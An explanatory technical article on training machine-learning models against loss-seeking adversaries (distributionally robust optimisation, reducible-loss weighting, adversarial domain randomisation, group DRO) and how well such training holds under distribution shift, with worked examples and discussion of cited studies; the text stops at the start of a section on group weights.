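# Training against an adversary that seeks high loss, and how well the result holds under distribution shift

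## Average loss, worst-case loss and distribution shift

Training against an adversary means fitting a machine-learning model, the learner, on examples that a second procedure, the adversary, picks, weights or generates. The adversary scores higher when the learner does worse on those examples. The aim is robustness, meaning that a learner trained on its worst cases should lose less accuracy when the data it is used on differ from its training data. The idea has roots in statistics and operations research, and researchers have since applied it to image classifiers, robot controllers, maze-solving agents and language models.

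A loss function turns each prediction into a number that is higher the worse the prediction is. For a classifier the simplest choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that mean loss equals the error rate. Language models usually train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Average-loss training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest mean loss over $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$:

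$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The law of large numbers justifies minimizing average loss. With enough independent examples from one distribution, the mean loss over the sample comes close to the expected loss over the whole distribution, and a learner that is not too flexible will do about as well on fresh draws as on the sample. This holds only if the fresh draws come from the same distribution. When they do not, more data can even hurt. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained a language model on Yelp reviews and measured a perplexity of 32 on reviews (perplexity is a transformed log loss, and lower is better). Training on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% newswire raised the perplexity on reviews to 43, because the average loss over that mixture depends mostly on the news.

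### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, treats data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions of the world, and distinguishes two cases. In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in the training data, but the proportions differ. In domain generalisation, the test domains are new, as when a tumour detector is trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and then used on slides from another. One WILDS task is to classify land use from satellite images. In the paper's illustration, accuracy on this task was 55.3% for images from the Americas and 32.8% for images from Africa, so overall accuracy depends heavily on how many images come from each region.

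Distribution shifts can also be classified by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, as when an income that once predicted home ownership no longer does. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, applies these terms to large pretrained models.

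Shifts that break shortcuts need to be separated from other kinds of shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) adopts a distinction between diversity shift, where test inputs come from regions the training data doesn't cover, and correlation shift, where an association that held in training weakens or reverses. *Change is Hard* (2023) divides subpopulation shifts into four types: a label is rare in training, an attribute such as a background is rare, an attribute is correlated with a label only in training, or an attribute is missing from the training data.

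An adversary that reweights the training data can reproduce any change in the proportions of groups already in it, but it cannot produce images from a hospital that nobody sampled or give old inputs labels they never had. To imitate those shifts, the adversary has to alter or generate examples, and those examples need correct labels from some source. Success on one kind of shift is also weak evidence of success on another. Koh and colleagues pointed to image models that withstood artificial corruption of the pictures but not a change of dataset.

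*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies small classifiers that read the internal activations of Google's Gemini models. It notes that large-scale pretraining has generally improved robustness to distribution shift, but that language models remain vulnerable to many shifts that occur in production, including long inputs and many-turn conversations.

### The minimax objective

Minimax training replaces the average with the worst case. The designer first fixes an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$, the collection of data distributions from which the adversary may choose, and then looks for the learner that solves

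$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

For a given learner, the expectation is its mean loss on data from $Q$. The maximum finds the $Q$ in the set for which that loss is highest, and the minimum selects the learner whose highest loss is lowest. Training against an adversary that chooses among distributions in this way is usually called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). If the set contains only the training distribution, the objective reduces to average-loss training.

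The formula describes a zero-sum game. The learner commits to $\theta$, the adversary responds with $Q$, and the adversary's reward is the learner's expected loss. The underlying rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed between 1939 and 1950, is to choose the decision whose worst outcome is least bad (in terms of payoffs, the maximin rule). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the version with distributions to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They call the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem". In machine learning, the two sides usually take turns. The adversary shifts weight towards distributions with high loss, and the learner updates on the new mixture.

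A small example shows how the choice of objective changes the choice of model. Suppose that the training data are 95% group A and 5% group B. Model 1 errs on 2% of A and 40% of B, and model 2 errs on 6% of A and 10% of B. Their overall error depends on the share of B in the data:

| Share of group B | Error of model 1 | Error of model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 5% (training data) | 3.9% | 6.2% |
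| 11.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 8% |
| 100% | 40% | 10% |

Average-loss training selects model 1 because its average error is 3.9%, against 6.2% for model 2. If the two groups have equal shares, model 2 has a much lower error, 8% against 21%. When group B makes up a share $p$ of the data, the error is $2+38p$ per cent for model 1 and $6+4p$ per cent for model 2. The two are equal at $p = 4/34$, or about 11.8%.

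The model that minimax training selects depends on the uncertainty set. Both models do worse on B than on A, so the adversary chooses the largest share of B that the set allows. If B can make up at most 10% of the data, the worst-case losses are 5.8% for model 1 and 6.4% for model 2, so minimax training again selects model 1. If the maximum share is above 11.8%, it selects model 2. Allowing every mixture therefore protects against a change in the population, but the selected model does 2.3 percentage points worse on the training mix. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely the change is, which the minimax objective doesn't take into account.

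Early work on DRO built the uncertainty set by fixing a few moments, such as the mean and variance, and including every distribution that matched them. Kuhn and colleagues, who use the term "ambiguity set", object that very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets always contain implausible distributions. Later work includes all distributions within some radius of the training data. The radius can be a divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, or a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A more restrictive set contains only mixtures of groups named in advance. The worst mixture puts all its weight on one group, so the minimax objective becomes the loss of the worst group.

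The set of distributions an adversary can choose from can easily be too wide. Oren and colleagues showed this with a toy corpus of six sentences, one of them ungrammatical and very rare. An adversary that can pick individual sentences puts weight on the ungrammatical one, and a learner that does well against it gives that sentence a high probability. An adversary restricted to topics cannot single out that sentence. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the design of useful sets as an open problem, since a set that is too broad gives a conservative model that underfits, while one that is too narrow misses the variation that matters.

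### Why training on hard examples can help

The most direct argument is a bound that takes one line to prove. If the distribution met in use, $Q_{\text{test}}$, is a member of the uncertainty set, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_{\text{test}}}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]\ \le\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member. Whoever deploys model 2 from the example knows that its error will not exceed 10% on any mixture of A and B, provided that the error rates within each group stay the same. The corresponding ceiling for model 1 is 40%. Neither figure covers a third group, or a group B whose members have themselves changed.

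With finite data the true distributions are unknown, so the condition can only be met with some probability. Kuhn and colleagues show that, in general, if the set built from the sample contains the distribution that produced the sample with probability at least $1-\eta$, then with that same probability the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the true loss for every candidate decision at once. Meeting the condition can require many samples. For a Wasserstein ball in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ above 2, halving the necessary radius takes $2^d$ times as many samples, or 1,024 times as many with ten variables. Linear prediction models avoid this requirement because their data can be projected onto a single dimension.

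That result concerns fresh data from the original source. Under a shift, the radius must also cover the distance to the new distribution, which nobody knows beforehand. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) points out a gap in the theory here, because existing bounds for DRO describe performance either without any shift or in the worst case. A larger set can therefore only make the bound worse, even though it may be needed to include the new distribution. Results on real tabular data have been discouraging. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), which studies shifts in the relation between inputs and labels, cites findings that DRO and related methods had been ineffective on real tabular shifts. A likely reason is that the sets did not contain the changes that occurred, or contained so many others that guarding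 against them hurt performance more than it helped.

An adversary can also reduce the number of samples the learner needs. In the example, only one training case in twenty teaches the learner anything about group B, and an adversary that gains from errors on B will request more cases from that group. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) calculates how large the reduction can be for a learner that may draw from $k$ distributions and has to predict well on all of them. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the learner's model class, a measure of richness equal to the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If a perfect predictor exists, the learner needs a number of samples proportional to $d \times k$ when it fixes its sample sizes in advance, but roughly $d + k$ when it uses its errors so far to decide where to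 sample.

One of their constructions shows how sampling in rounds reduces the number of samples needed. Take $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 100$, and drop constant factors. One distribution needs 1,000 samples to learn, ten need 100 each, and the other 89 need only 10 each, but the learner doesn't know in advance which is which. With a single round of sampling, it has to draw 1,000 from each, or 100,000 in total. With three rounds, it can draw 10 from each and learn the easy ones, then 100 from each of the remaining eleven, and then 1,000 from the last, for a total of about 3,100. Similarly, after each round the general algorithm raises the weight of every distribution on which the latest predictor's error is above a threshold and lowers the weight of the others. At the end it takes a majority vote over the predictors from all rounds. In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues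 (2023) extended the efficient rate to problems without a perfect predictor, where the number of samples still grows with $d + k$ rather than $d \times k$. They too regard adaptive sampling as necessary for this rate.

This saving requires that high error mean too little training, which is true when the labels are correct and a good predictor exists. It also requires new samples, because giving a rare group more weight in a fixed dataset just repeats the same few examples.

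Hard examples can also discourage a model from relying on shortcuts. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that uses only the background is right on most of the images, so minimizing average loss does little to discourage this shortcut. The classifier is nearly always wrong on those 56 images, so its worst-case loss is close to the maximum if the uncertainty set contains that group by itself. This depends on having exceptions in the data. If every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, no weighting of the images could distinguish bird from background.

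A low worst-case loss on the training data may not carry over to new data when the model is a large neural network. Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks to convergence on average loss, using Waterbirds, celebrity faces and pairs of sentences. Accuracy on the worst group was at least 99.9% in training, but on test data it was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7% respectively. The networks had fitted the rare examples without learning a rule that worked on others like them. Every group's training loss is already near zero in such a network, so an adversary that uses only training loss has nothing left to exploit. Small groups are the most prone to this drop in accuracy. In a Waterbirds model regularised more strongly to keep it from fitting the training data perfectly, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest.

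None of the three arguments shows that average-loss training must do badly under shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* cites a result from DomainBed, a collection of image datasets for testing models on new domains. Carefully implemented ERM matched or beat many methods designed to handle new domains, so outperforming a poorly tuned ERM baseline is weak evidence that a method handles shift better.

### Loss that no learner can remove

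So far a high loss has stood for something left to learn. Some of it never is. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, or the outcome is partly a coin toss, or the inputs lack the information that would settle the matter, even the best learner makes errors. Write $L_Q(\theta)$ for the learner's expected loss on a distribution $Q$, and $L^*_Q$ for the lowest that any learner in the class could reach there. Then

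$$L_Q(\theta) = L^*_Q + \big[L_Q(\theta) - L^*_Q\big]$$

where $L^*_Q$ is the irreducible loss and the bracket is the reducible part. The lowest achievable loss is rarely known, so in practice people subtract the loss of a reference model, and the difference is the excess loss.

In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) consider patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. The researchers prove that if two groups come from the same population and one has had additional tests, its lowest achievable loss is no higher than the other's, and it will often be lower. The patients with fewer tests may then show a higher loss however well the model fits them, even if nobody has made a mistake. Irreducible loss depends on the information available, so another scan can make some of it reducible.

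An adversary rewarded for raw loss eventually concentrates on the irreducible part. Training shrinks only the reducible part, so after a while the examples with the highest remaining loss are largely those that training cannot improve, and the adversary keeps choosing them. If we add a group C whose labels are fair coin tosses to the two-model example, both models err on 50% of it. If the uncertainty set includes C by itself, the adversary puts all its weight there, the worst case is 50% for either model, and the minimax objective no longer distinguishes them. If we instead subtract the lower of the two models' errors on each group from both models' errors there, group C contributes nothing. Model 1's largest excess is then 30 points (on B) and model 2's is 4 points (on A), so the objective selects model 2 as before.

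*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which minimax training on raw loss picks the wrong model. The task is to estimate a mean under squared error. The first distribution always yields 0.1. The second yields 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its mean is 0.5 and its irreducible loss is 0.25. The candidate estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. Their losses are 0.04 and 0.25 on the first distribution, and 0.29 and 0.26 on the second. Minimax training on raw loss picks 0.6 because its worst loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the other estimate. This lowers the loss on the second distribution by 0.03 but raises it on the first by 0.21. Minimizing the worst-case regret, which is a candidate's loss minus the better candidate's loss on the same distribution, picks 0.3 instead.

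The subtraction would make no difference in average-loss training. Konti and colleagues note that when the group weights are fixed, it lowers the objective by the same constant for every learner. It matters only when an adversary sets the weights, because the amount subtracted then depends on the adversary's choice.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, measured the damage in image classification. At each step they drew a large batch at random and trained on the tenth of it that scored highest, either by current loss or by reducible loss, which they computed by subtracting the loss of a small model trained on separate data. Uniform random selection served as the comparison. For the noisy versions they switched labels at random with a probability of 10%. The final test accuracies were:

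| Dataset | Highest loss | Uniform | Highest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% label noise | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100, original labels | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% label noise | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M, labels from the web | 65% | 70% | 72% |

With clean labels on CIFAR-10, picking the hardest images was better than picking at random. A modest amount of label noise turned this 3-point gain into a 57-point deficit, and selection by loss picked far more mislabelled images than uniform selection. The hardest images also made poor training material on the original CIFAR-100, so label noise is not the only cause. Mindermann and colleagues name outliers as another, meaning images with unusual features that seldom recur at test time. All these tests used data from the training distribution, so they are evidence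 about wasted training but provide little evidence about distribution shift.

In text, the irreducible part of the loss is large even without errors, because a sentence can reasonably continue in many ways. Oren and colleagues found that an adversary using raw log loss drove training almost entirely towards difficult topics such as long news stories. They subtracted from the loss an estimate of each topic's unpredictability, using a simple model of word pairs. *DoReMi* (2023) later used the same kind of correction to set the proportions of text sources for pretraining. It replaced the word-pair model with a reference language model and set negative differences to zero.

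The correction depends on how accurate the reference losses are relative to one another. An error that is the same for every group is harmless because it doesn't change the adversary's ranking, but a reference loss that is too high for one group understates how much that group could still improve. To guard against this, Konti and colleagues estimate each group's achievable loss on held-out patients, then lower the estimate by a margin that is larger for smaller groups. On medical datasets, they report worst-group losses up to 79% lower than those of earlier methods, but their system also changes how learned information is shared between groups, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the subtraction alone.

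The choice of reference model raises a further difficulty under distribution shift. Mindermann and colleagues trained theirs on data with the same class proportions as the training set. When they made most classes of CIFAR-100 rare, the reference model did badly on the rare classes, so the method treated their loss as irreducible and chose them somewhat less often than uniform sampling would. This is sensible for accuracy on the original distribution, but if the rare classes become common, the method should choose them more often. They suggest training the reference model on more balanced data.

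Excess loss is not always the better target either. Agarwal and Zhang also describe three models whose losses are 0, 0.50 and slightly over 0.50 on one distribution, and 1, 0.90 and 0.40 on another. The second model narrowly has the lowest worst-case excess loss, but the third has the lowest worst-case raw loss. The second model's loss is only slightly lower than the third's on the first distribution and is 0.50 higher on the other, so Agarwal and Zhang consider raw worst-case loss arguably the right guide here.

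## A simulator policy paid for the learner's errors

A simulator can supply an adversary with new examples that already have correct labels. The simulator renders an image from settings such as the type, position and colour of each object, and the same settings determine the label. But rendered images differ from real ones, so a learner trained only on renderings faces a distribution shift when it is used on images from a real camera.

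The usual response is domain randomisation, which draws the settings at random, normally with equal probability across ranges fixed by a designer, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes an early success from 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained a detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) trace the approach to the Monte Carlo method of the 1940s, which computes results by repeated random sampling. They credit Jakobi and colleagues with arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot, in 1995, which relied on adding random noise to the sensors and motors during training. The variations need not be realistic,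 since even random colour patterns that no real object has can make object detectors more robust.

The designer still has to decide which settings may vary. In *Leveraging Simulation for Computer Vision*, Khirodkar (2019) gives the example of a car's colour, which can vary freely if the task is to find cars but not if it is to find red cars. Khirodkar also switched off one kind of variation at a time. Fixing the textures hurt car detection the most, while fixing the cars' shapes did the most harm to estimates of which way they were facing.

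### The adversary's reward and its update

Khirodkar and Kitani (2018), in *Adversarial Domain Randomization*, objected that drawing simulator settings uniformly keeps producing images the learner already handles well, so they let an adversary choose the settings. In the first version, written with Donghyun Yoo, they called the method VADRA. The paper was revised in August 2021.

Write $\xi$ for the simulator settings, $g(\xi)$ for the labelled image they produce, and $p_\phi(\xi)$ for the probability that the adversary, whose parameters are $\phi$, picks those settings. The objective is

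$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[\ell(\theta; g(\xi))\big]$$

This is minimax training with an uncertainty set that contains every distribution the adversary can put on the settings. In each round, the adversary draws settings, the simulator renders an image, and the learner trains on it. The adversary then draws again, and its reward is the learner's loss on the second image. If the image counts in the experiments below include only the images that the learner trained on, the adversarial runs rendered twice as many images as the uniform runs.

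The learner's update is ordinary gradient descent, but the adversary's is harder. Its gradient can't pass through most rendering engines, and many settings are discrete choices, such as car or person. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, avoids the problem with an identity from calculus, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. With $r(\xi)$ as the reward,

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}[r(\xi)] = \sum_\xi r(\xi)\,\nabla_\phi\, p_\phi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[r(\xi)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(\xi)\big]$$

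The right-hand side is an average over the adversary's own draws, so a batch of $M$ draws is enough to estimate it:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(r(\xi_i)-b\big)\,\nabla_\phi\log p_\phi(\xi_i)$$

The simulator can be a black box, because the formula uses only the rewards and the adversary's probabilities. The baseline $b$ is a typical reward, which Khirodkar and Kitani compute from earlier rewards. Subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy, and makes settings with above-average loss more likely and the others less likely.

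Suppose that the only setting is the size of an object, that the adversary gives each of three sizes a probability of one third, and that the learner's losses are 0.1 on large objects, 0.3 on medium ones and 0.9 on small ones. The adversary stores a score for each size, initially zero. To get probabilities, it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum. Take a batch with one image of each size, the mean loss of 0.433 as the baseline, and a step size of 1. For this kind of adversary, each score then changes by a third of the difference between its loss and the baseline:

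| Size | Loss | Loss minus baseline | New score | Exponential | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.1 | −0.333 | −0.111 | 0.895 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 0.3 | −0.133 | −0.044 | 0.957 | 0.32 |
| Small | 0.9 | +0.467 | +0.156 | 1.168 | 0.39 |

The learner now trains on more small objects. Suppose this helps and its losses fall to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Medium objects are now the hardest, but the next expected step only moves the probabilities to about 0.29, 0.33 and 0.39, so the adversary still picks small objects most often and lags behind the change in the learner's weaknesses. If the losses had never changed, repeated steps would eventually have put nearly all the probability on small objects, because the reward includes no term for variety.

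The abstract of the revised paper gets the sign of the reward wrong. It defines the reward as the negative of the learner's loss, which contradicts the objective. In the example, a negative reward would move the probabilities to 0.37, 0.35 and 0.28, and the learner would practise on what it already does well. The method section correctly sets the reward equal to the loss. The car-detection experiment is consistent with this, because its reward is the negative of the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, and a small overlap is a large error.

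### Tests on rendered and real images

The simplest test used objects from CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes of simple shapes. Each image showed one object, and the learner had to name its colour. The adversary chose the object's colour, shape, material and size, with a separate probability for each combination. (Khirodkar and Kitani count 252 combinations, but the options they list multiply to 216.) The target was 5,000 rendered images containing only spheres. Over ten runs, the adversary increasingly chose the smallest objects, which show the fewest coloured pixels, and the learner needed fewer images than under uniform sampling. The distribution shift is mild because uniform sampling also produces spheres.

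On Syn2Real, a much harder benchmark, the learner trained on renderings of 3D models and had to classify real photographs into twelve classes. The adversary controlled only the object's class, so in effect it chose the class proportions. With the full set of about 150,000 images, mean accuracy rose from 28.1% under uniform sampling to 35.9% with the adversary. Accuracy fell only for aeroplanes and trains, and it rose most for trucks, from 4% to 29%. According to Khirodkar's thesis, the adversary shifted towards easily confused classes, such as bicycles and motorbikes, and away from distinctive ones, such as knives and plants.

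With 10,000 images, uniform sampling reached 8.1% accuracy and adversarial sampling 15.3%. Guessing among twelve classes would give 8.3%, so the uniform learner had learned nothing that carried over to photographs. A learner trained on real photographs reached 87.2%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the difference between renderings and photographs, which a better choice of classes can't remove.

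The third test was to detect cars in VIRAT, a collection of real surveillance video of places such as car parks. The simulator modelled the car park, and the adversary controlled whether to put a car, a person or a distracting shape in each of 45 cells on the ground. Lighting, textures, car models and poses stayed random. The adversary learned to put objects far from the camera, where they looked small, and objects were often partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. The score is average precision (AP), on a scale from 0 to 100, which summarises how many cars the detector finds and how many false alarms it raises.

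Adversarial sampling won with every number of training images. A detection counted only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 0.7 of the area they covered together:

| Training images | Uniform sampling, AP | Adversarial sampling, AP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.6 | 31.4 |
| 10,000 | 32.1 | 43.8 |
| 25,000 | 43.7 | 56.0 |
| 50,000 | 54.9 | 78.2 |
| 100,000 | 75.8 | 88.6 |

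The adversarial learner clearly needed less data. With 50,000 images, it was ahead of the uniform learner with 100,000. But the table doesn't show which method would do better with more than 100,000 images, the largest number tested. The adversarial learner's lead was 10.8 to 12.3 points up to 25,000 images, rose to 23.3 with 50,000 and fell to 12.8 with 100,000.

The lead could shrink further with more images if the adversary's main benefit is that the learner needs fewer of them. Suppose one random scene in twenty is difficult. Then 10,000 uniformly sampled images contain about 500 difficult ones, while an adversary that raises their share to one in five supplies 2,000. With more images, uniform sampling also supplies as many difficult scenes as the learner needs, and after that the adversary's extra ones add little. They also replace ordinary scenes, which may be what real video mostly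 contains. Reaching a given accuracy with fewer images is therefore not evidence of higher accuracy when images are plentiful. Accuracy with plentiful images often matters more, since a simulator can keep rendering them.

### What the distance bound supports

Khirodkar and Kitani also offer a theoretical argument, which borrows a bound from research on learning from several sources. They divide the simulator's output into $N$ source domains, for example one for each make of car, and train on a mixture with weights $\alpha$. Let $h_\alpha$ be the classifier with the lowest error on that mixture, $h_T$ the one with the lowest error on the target, and $\epsilon_T$ the error on the target. Then

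$$\epsilon_T(h_\alpha)\ \le\ \epsilon_T(h_T) + 2\gamma_\alpha + d(D_\alpha, D_T)$$

The term $\gamma_\alpha$ is the lowest total error that a single classifier can achieve on the mixture and the target, and it is large if they label the same inputs differently. The distance $d$ between their input distributions is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often the pair disagrees on one distribution and how often it disagrees on the other. The proof switches from target to mixture and back, and each switch adds at most $\gamma_\alpha + d/2$ to the bound.

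They then prove that the last two terms together are no larger for an equal mixture of all sources than they are on average for a single source. This follows from convexity, because the distance for a mixture of distributions is at most the average of their separate distances.

The result supports varied training data, but it doesn't favour an adversary. Suppose a simulator has two sources, large objects and small objects, and one classifier could label everything correctly, so that $\gamma_\alpha = 0$. If a share $s$ of the training images and a share $t$ of the target images show small objects, the distance is proportional to $|s-t|$. For a target with 10% small objects, training only on large ones gives a distance of 0.1 and training only on small ones gives 0.9, an average of 0.5. An equal mixture gives 0.4, which is below the average, as the theorem requires. An adversary that discovers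 small objects are difficult and raises their share to 80% increases the distance to 0.7. If the target had 90% small objects, the same adversary would reduce it to 0.1.

So adversarial sampling improves the bound only if the target happens to contain many of the cases that the learner finds difficult, and nothing in the theorem makes that likely. By the same convexity argument, unequal weights assigned to the sources at random do no better on average than equal ones. Khirodkar and Kitani conclude that the equal mixture is the best choice when no target images are available, which is an argument for ordinary domain randomisation. The bound also describes classifiers fitted with unlimited data, so it can't explain why adversarial sampling needs fewer training images, which is the main benefit in their experiments.

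The minimax guarantee supports the adversary more directly, but only if the simulator can produce the target distribution. Khirodkar and Kitani place only the CLEVR target within their simulator's range. They describe VIRAT as just outside it and Syn2Real as far outside.

### Adding a reward for realism

A second version of the method uses unlabelled images from the target. A separate classifier $D$ learns to tell target images from rendered ones using the learner's internal features $f(x)$, and outputs the probability that an image comes from the target. The adversary's reward becomes

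$$r(\xi) = \ell(\theta; g(\xi)) + w\log D\big(f(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the rendered image and $w$ sets the importance of resemblance. With $w=1$, an image with a loss of 0.9 that $D$ gives only a 10% chance of being real earns $0.9 - 2.3 = -1.4$. An easier image with a loss of 0.3 and a 60% chance earns $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$, so the adversary prefers it.

The additional term addresses the weakness in the theory because $D$ estimates the distance in the bound. On CLEVR, 1,000 unlabelled pictures of spheres were enough for the adversary to start producing spheres, and this version did best. Khirodkar and Kitani also add a term to the learner's loss that should make its features similar for rendered and real images. As printed, this term has the wrong sign unless its weight is negative, because minimising it would make rendered images easier for $D$ to identify.

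With 100,000 renderings and 5,000 unlabelled frames from VIRAT, AP rose from 75.8 to 84.7 for uniform sampling and from 88.6 to 93.6 for adversarial sampling. Training on labelled real frames gave an AP of 98.1. The Syn2Real experiments combined adversarial sampling with four existing methods for adapting a learner to unlabelled target data. It added 16.1 points to one of the weaker methods but only 0.9 to the strongest, which reached 85.5% without it. Alone, that strongest method improved on plain synthetic training by 57.4 points, compared with 7.8 for adversarial sampling alone, so when target images are available, using them matters far more than finding difficult renderings.

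### Learned simulator distributions since then

Later researchers kept the idea of learning which settings to simulate, but many changed the reward. Most of this work is in robotics, where the learner is a controller that earns a score for completing a task.

In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) reward the adversary when a classifier can tell the controller's behaviour in a modified simulator from its behaviour in a fixed reference simulator. In one task, a spacecraft had to land with an engine strength between 8 and 20, and weak engines made landing harder. Training only on strengths from 8 to 11 gave better results across the whole range than training uniformly on all of it. The learned adversary came close to this hand-picked range without being told which engines were difficult. It sampled almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on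 strong engines until the controller had mastered them, and then moved to weak ones. Mehta and colleagues set the lower limit at 8 knowing that the task becomes impossible below 7.5, and without a limit the adversary could have kept choosing engines too weak to land the spacecraft.

Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, criticise adversarial methods for typically assuming that every sampled environment is solvable. Their own method, GoFlow, rewards the distribution for the controller's success and for spreading out:

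$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\xi)\big] + a\,H(p) - c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p\big)$$

Here $J$ is the controller's score, $H$ is entropy (a measure of spread), and the last term penalises sudden changes in the distribution. If we ignore the last term and hold the controller fixed, the best distribution gives each setting a probability proportional to $e^{J/a}$. With the negative losses from the earlier example as scores and $a=1$, the probabilities are 0.44 for large objects, 0.36 for medium ones and 0.20 for small ones, the reverse of the adversary's order. As the controller improves on small objects, the distribution becomes more even, but an impossible setting stays rare however long training continues.

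Curtis and colleagues measured the share of settings in which the controller passed a success threshold. Across their simulated tasks, training with GoFlow gave a larger share than training with fixed or previously learned distributions. They also used GoFlow to train a real robot arm to insert gears. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related method to heating and cooling, with a distribution over simulated buildings that expands as the controller improves.

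A simpler approach has become common. In automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI used in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, the simulator starts with narrow parameter ranges and widens them when the controller does well enough. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a widely used robotics simulator, has this built in. *ADEPT* (2026) uses it to train robots for dexterous tasks, widening the ranges when the success rate passes a threshold, until object masses range from half to three times normal. Difficulty still increases with the learner's ability, but the simulator gets no reward for the learner's errors.

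Researchers still reward an adversary directly for causing failures when they can restrict what it generates. *SPHINX* (2026) trains a generator of traffic scenarios to maximise the driving system's loss while keeping the scenarios physically feasible and the traffic behaviour realistic. *Joint Training of Image Generator and Detector for Road Defect Detection* (2025) rewards an image generator for road defects that a detector misses, then retrains the detector on both real and generated images. This reward brings back the labelling problem that simulators avoid, since the detector may miss a defect only because the generator drew it too faintly to recognise.

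All of these methods depend on how well the simulator's settings match the changes that matter in use. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, note that the adversary in *Adversarial Domain Randomization* controlled only a few coarse settings, while lighting, texture and pose stayed random, so it could not search for difficult lighting or poses. They also point out that Khirodkar and Kitani reported average performance on the target, although the training objective concerns the worst case. Nugent and Deng search the generator for that worst case directly. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends reporting results for groups of conditions alongside the average. For VIRAT, separate scores for nearby, distant and partly hidden cars would show whether adversarial training had improved detection of the difficult cars but worsened detection of the easy ones.

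## Weighting known groups by their loss

An adversary doesn't need a simulator if someone can name in advance the groups of examples on which a learner is likely to fail. It can change only how much each group counts in training, not the examples themselves. Sagawa and colleagues, who created the Waterbirds dataset, built such an adversary into a method called group DRO to counter spurious correlations. These are patterns that predict the label on most of the training data but have nothing to do with what the label means, such as the water behind most waterbirds.

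Each group combines one label with one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The background points to the right answer in two of them and to the wrong answer in the other two. Every training example needs a group label, but the learner sees only the image, since nobody will supply the group in use. With $m$ groups, and $L_g(\theta)$ for the learner's mean loss on group $g$, the objective is

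$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

The adversary sets the group weights $q_g$, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the maximum weighted loss is the loss of the worst group.

### From losses to weights

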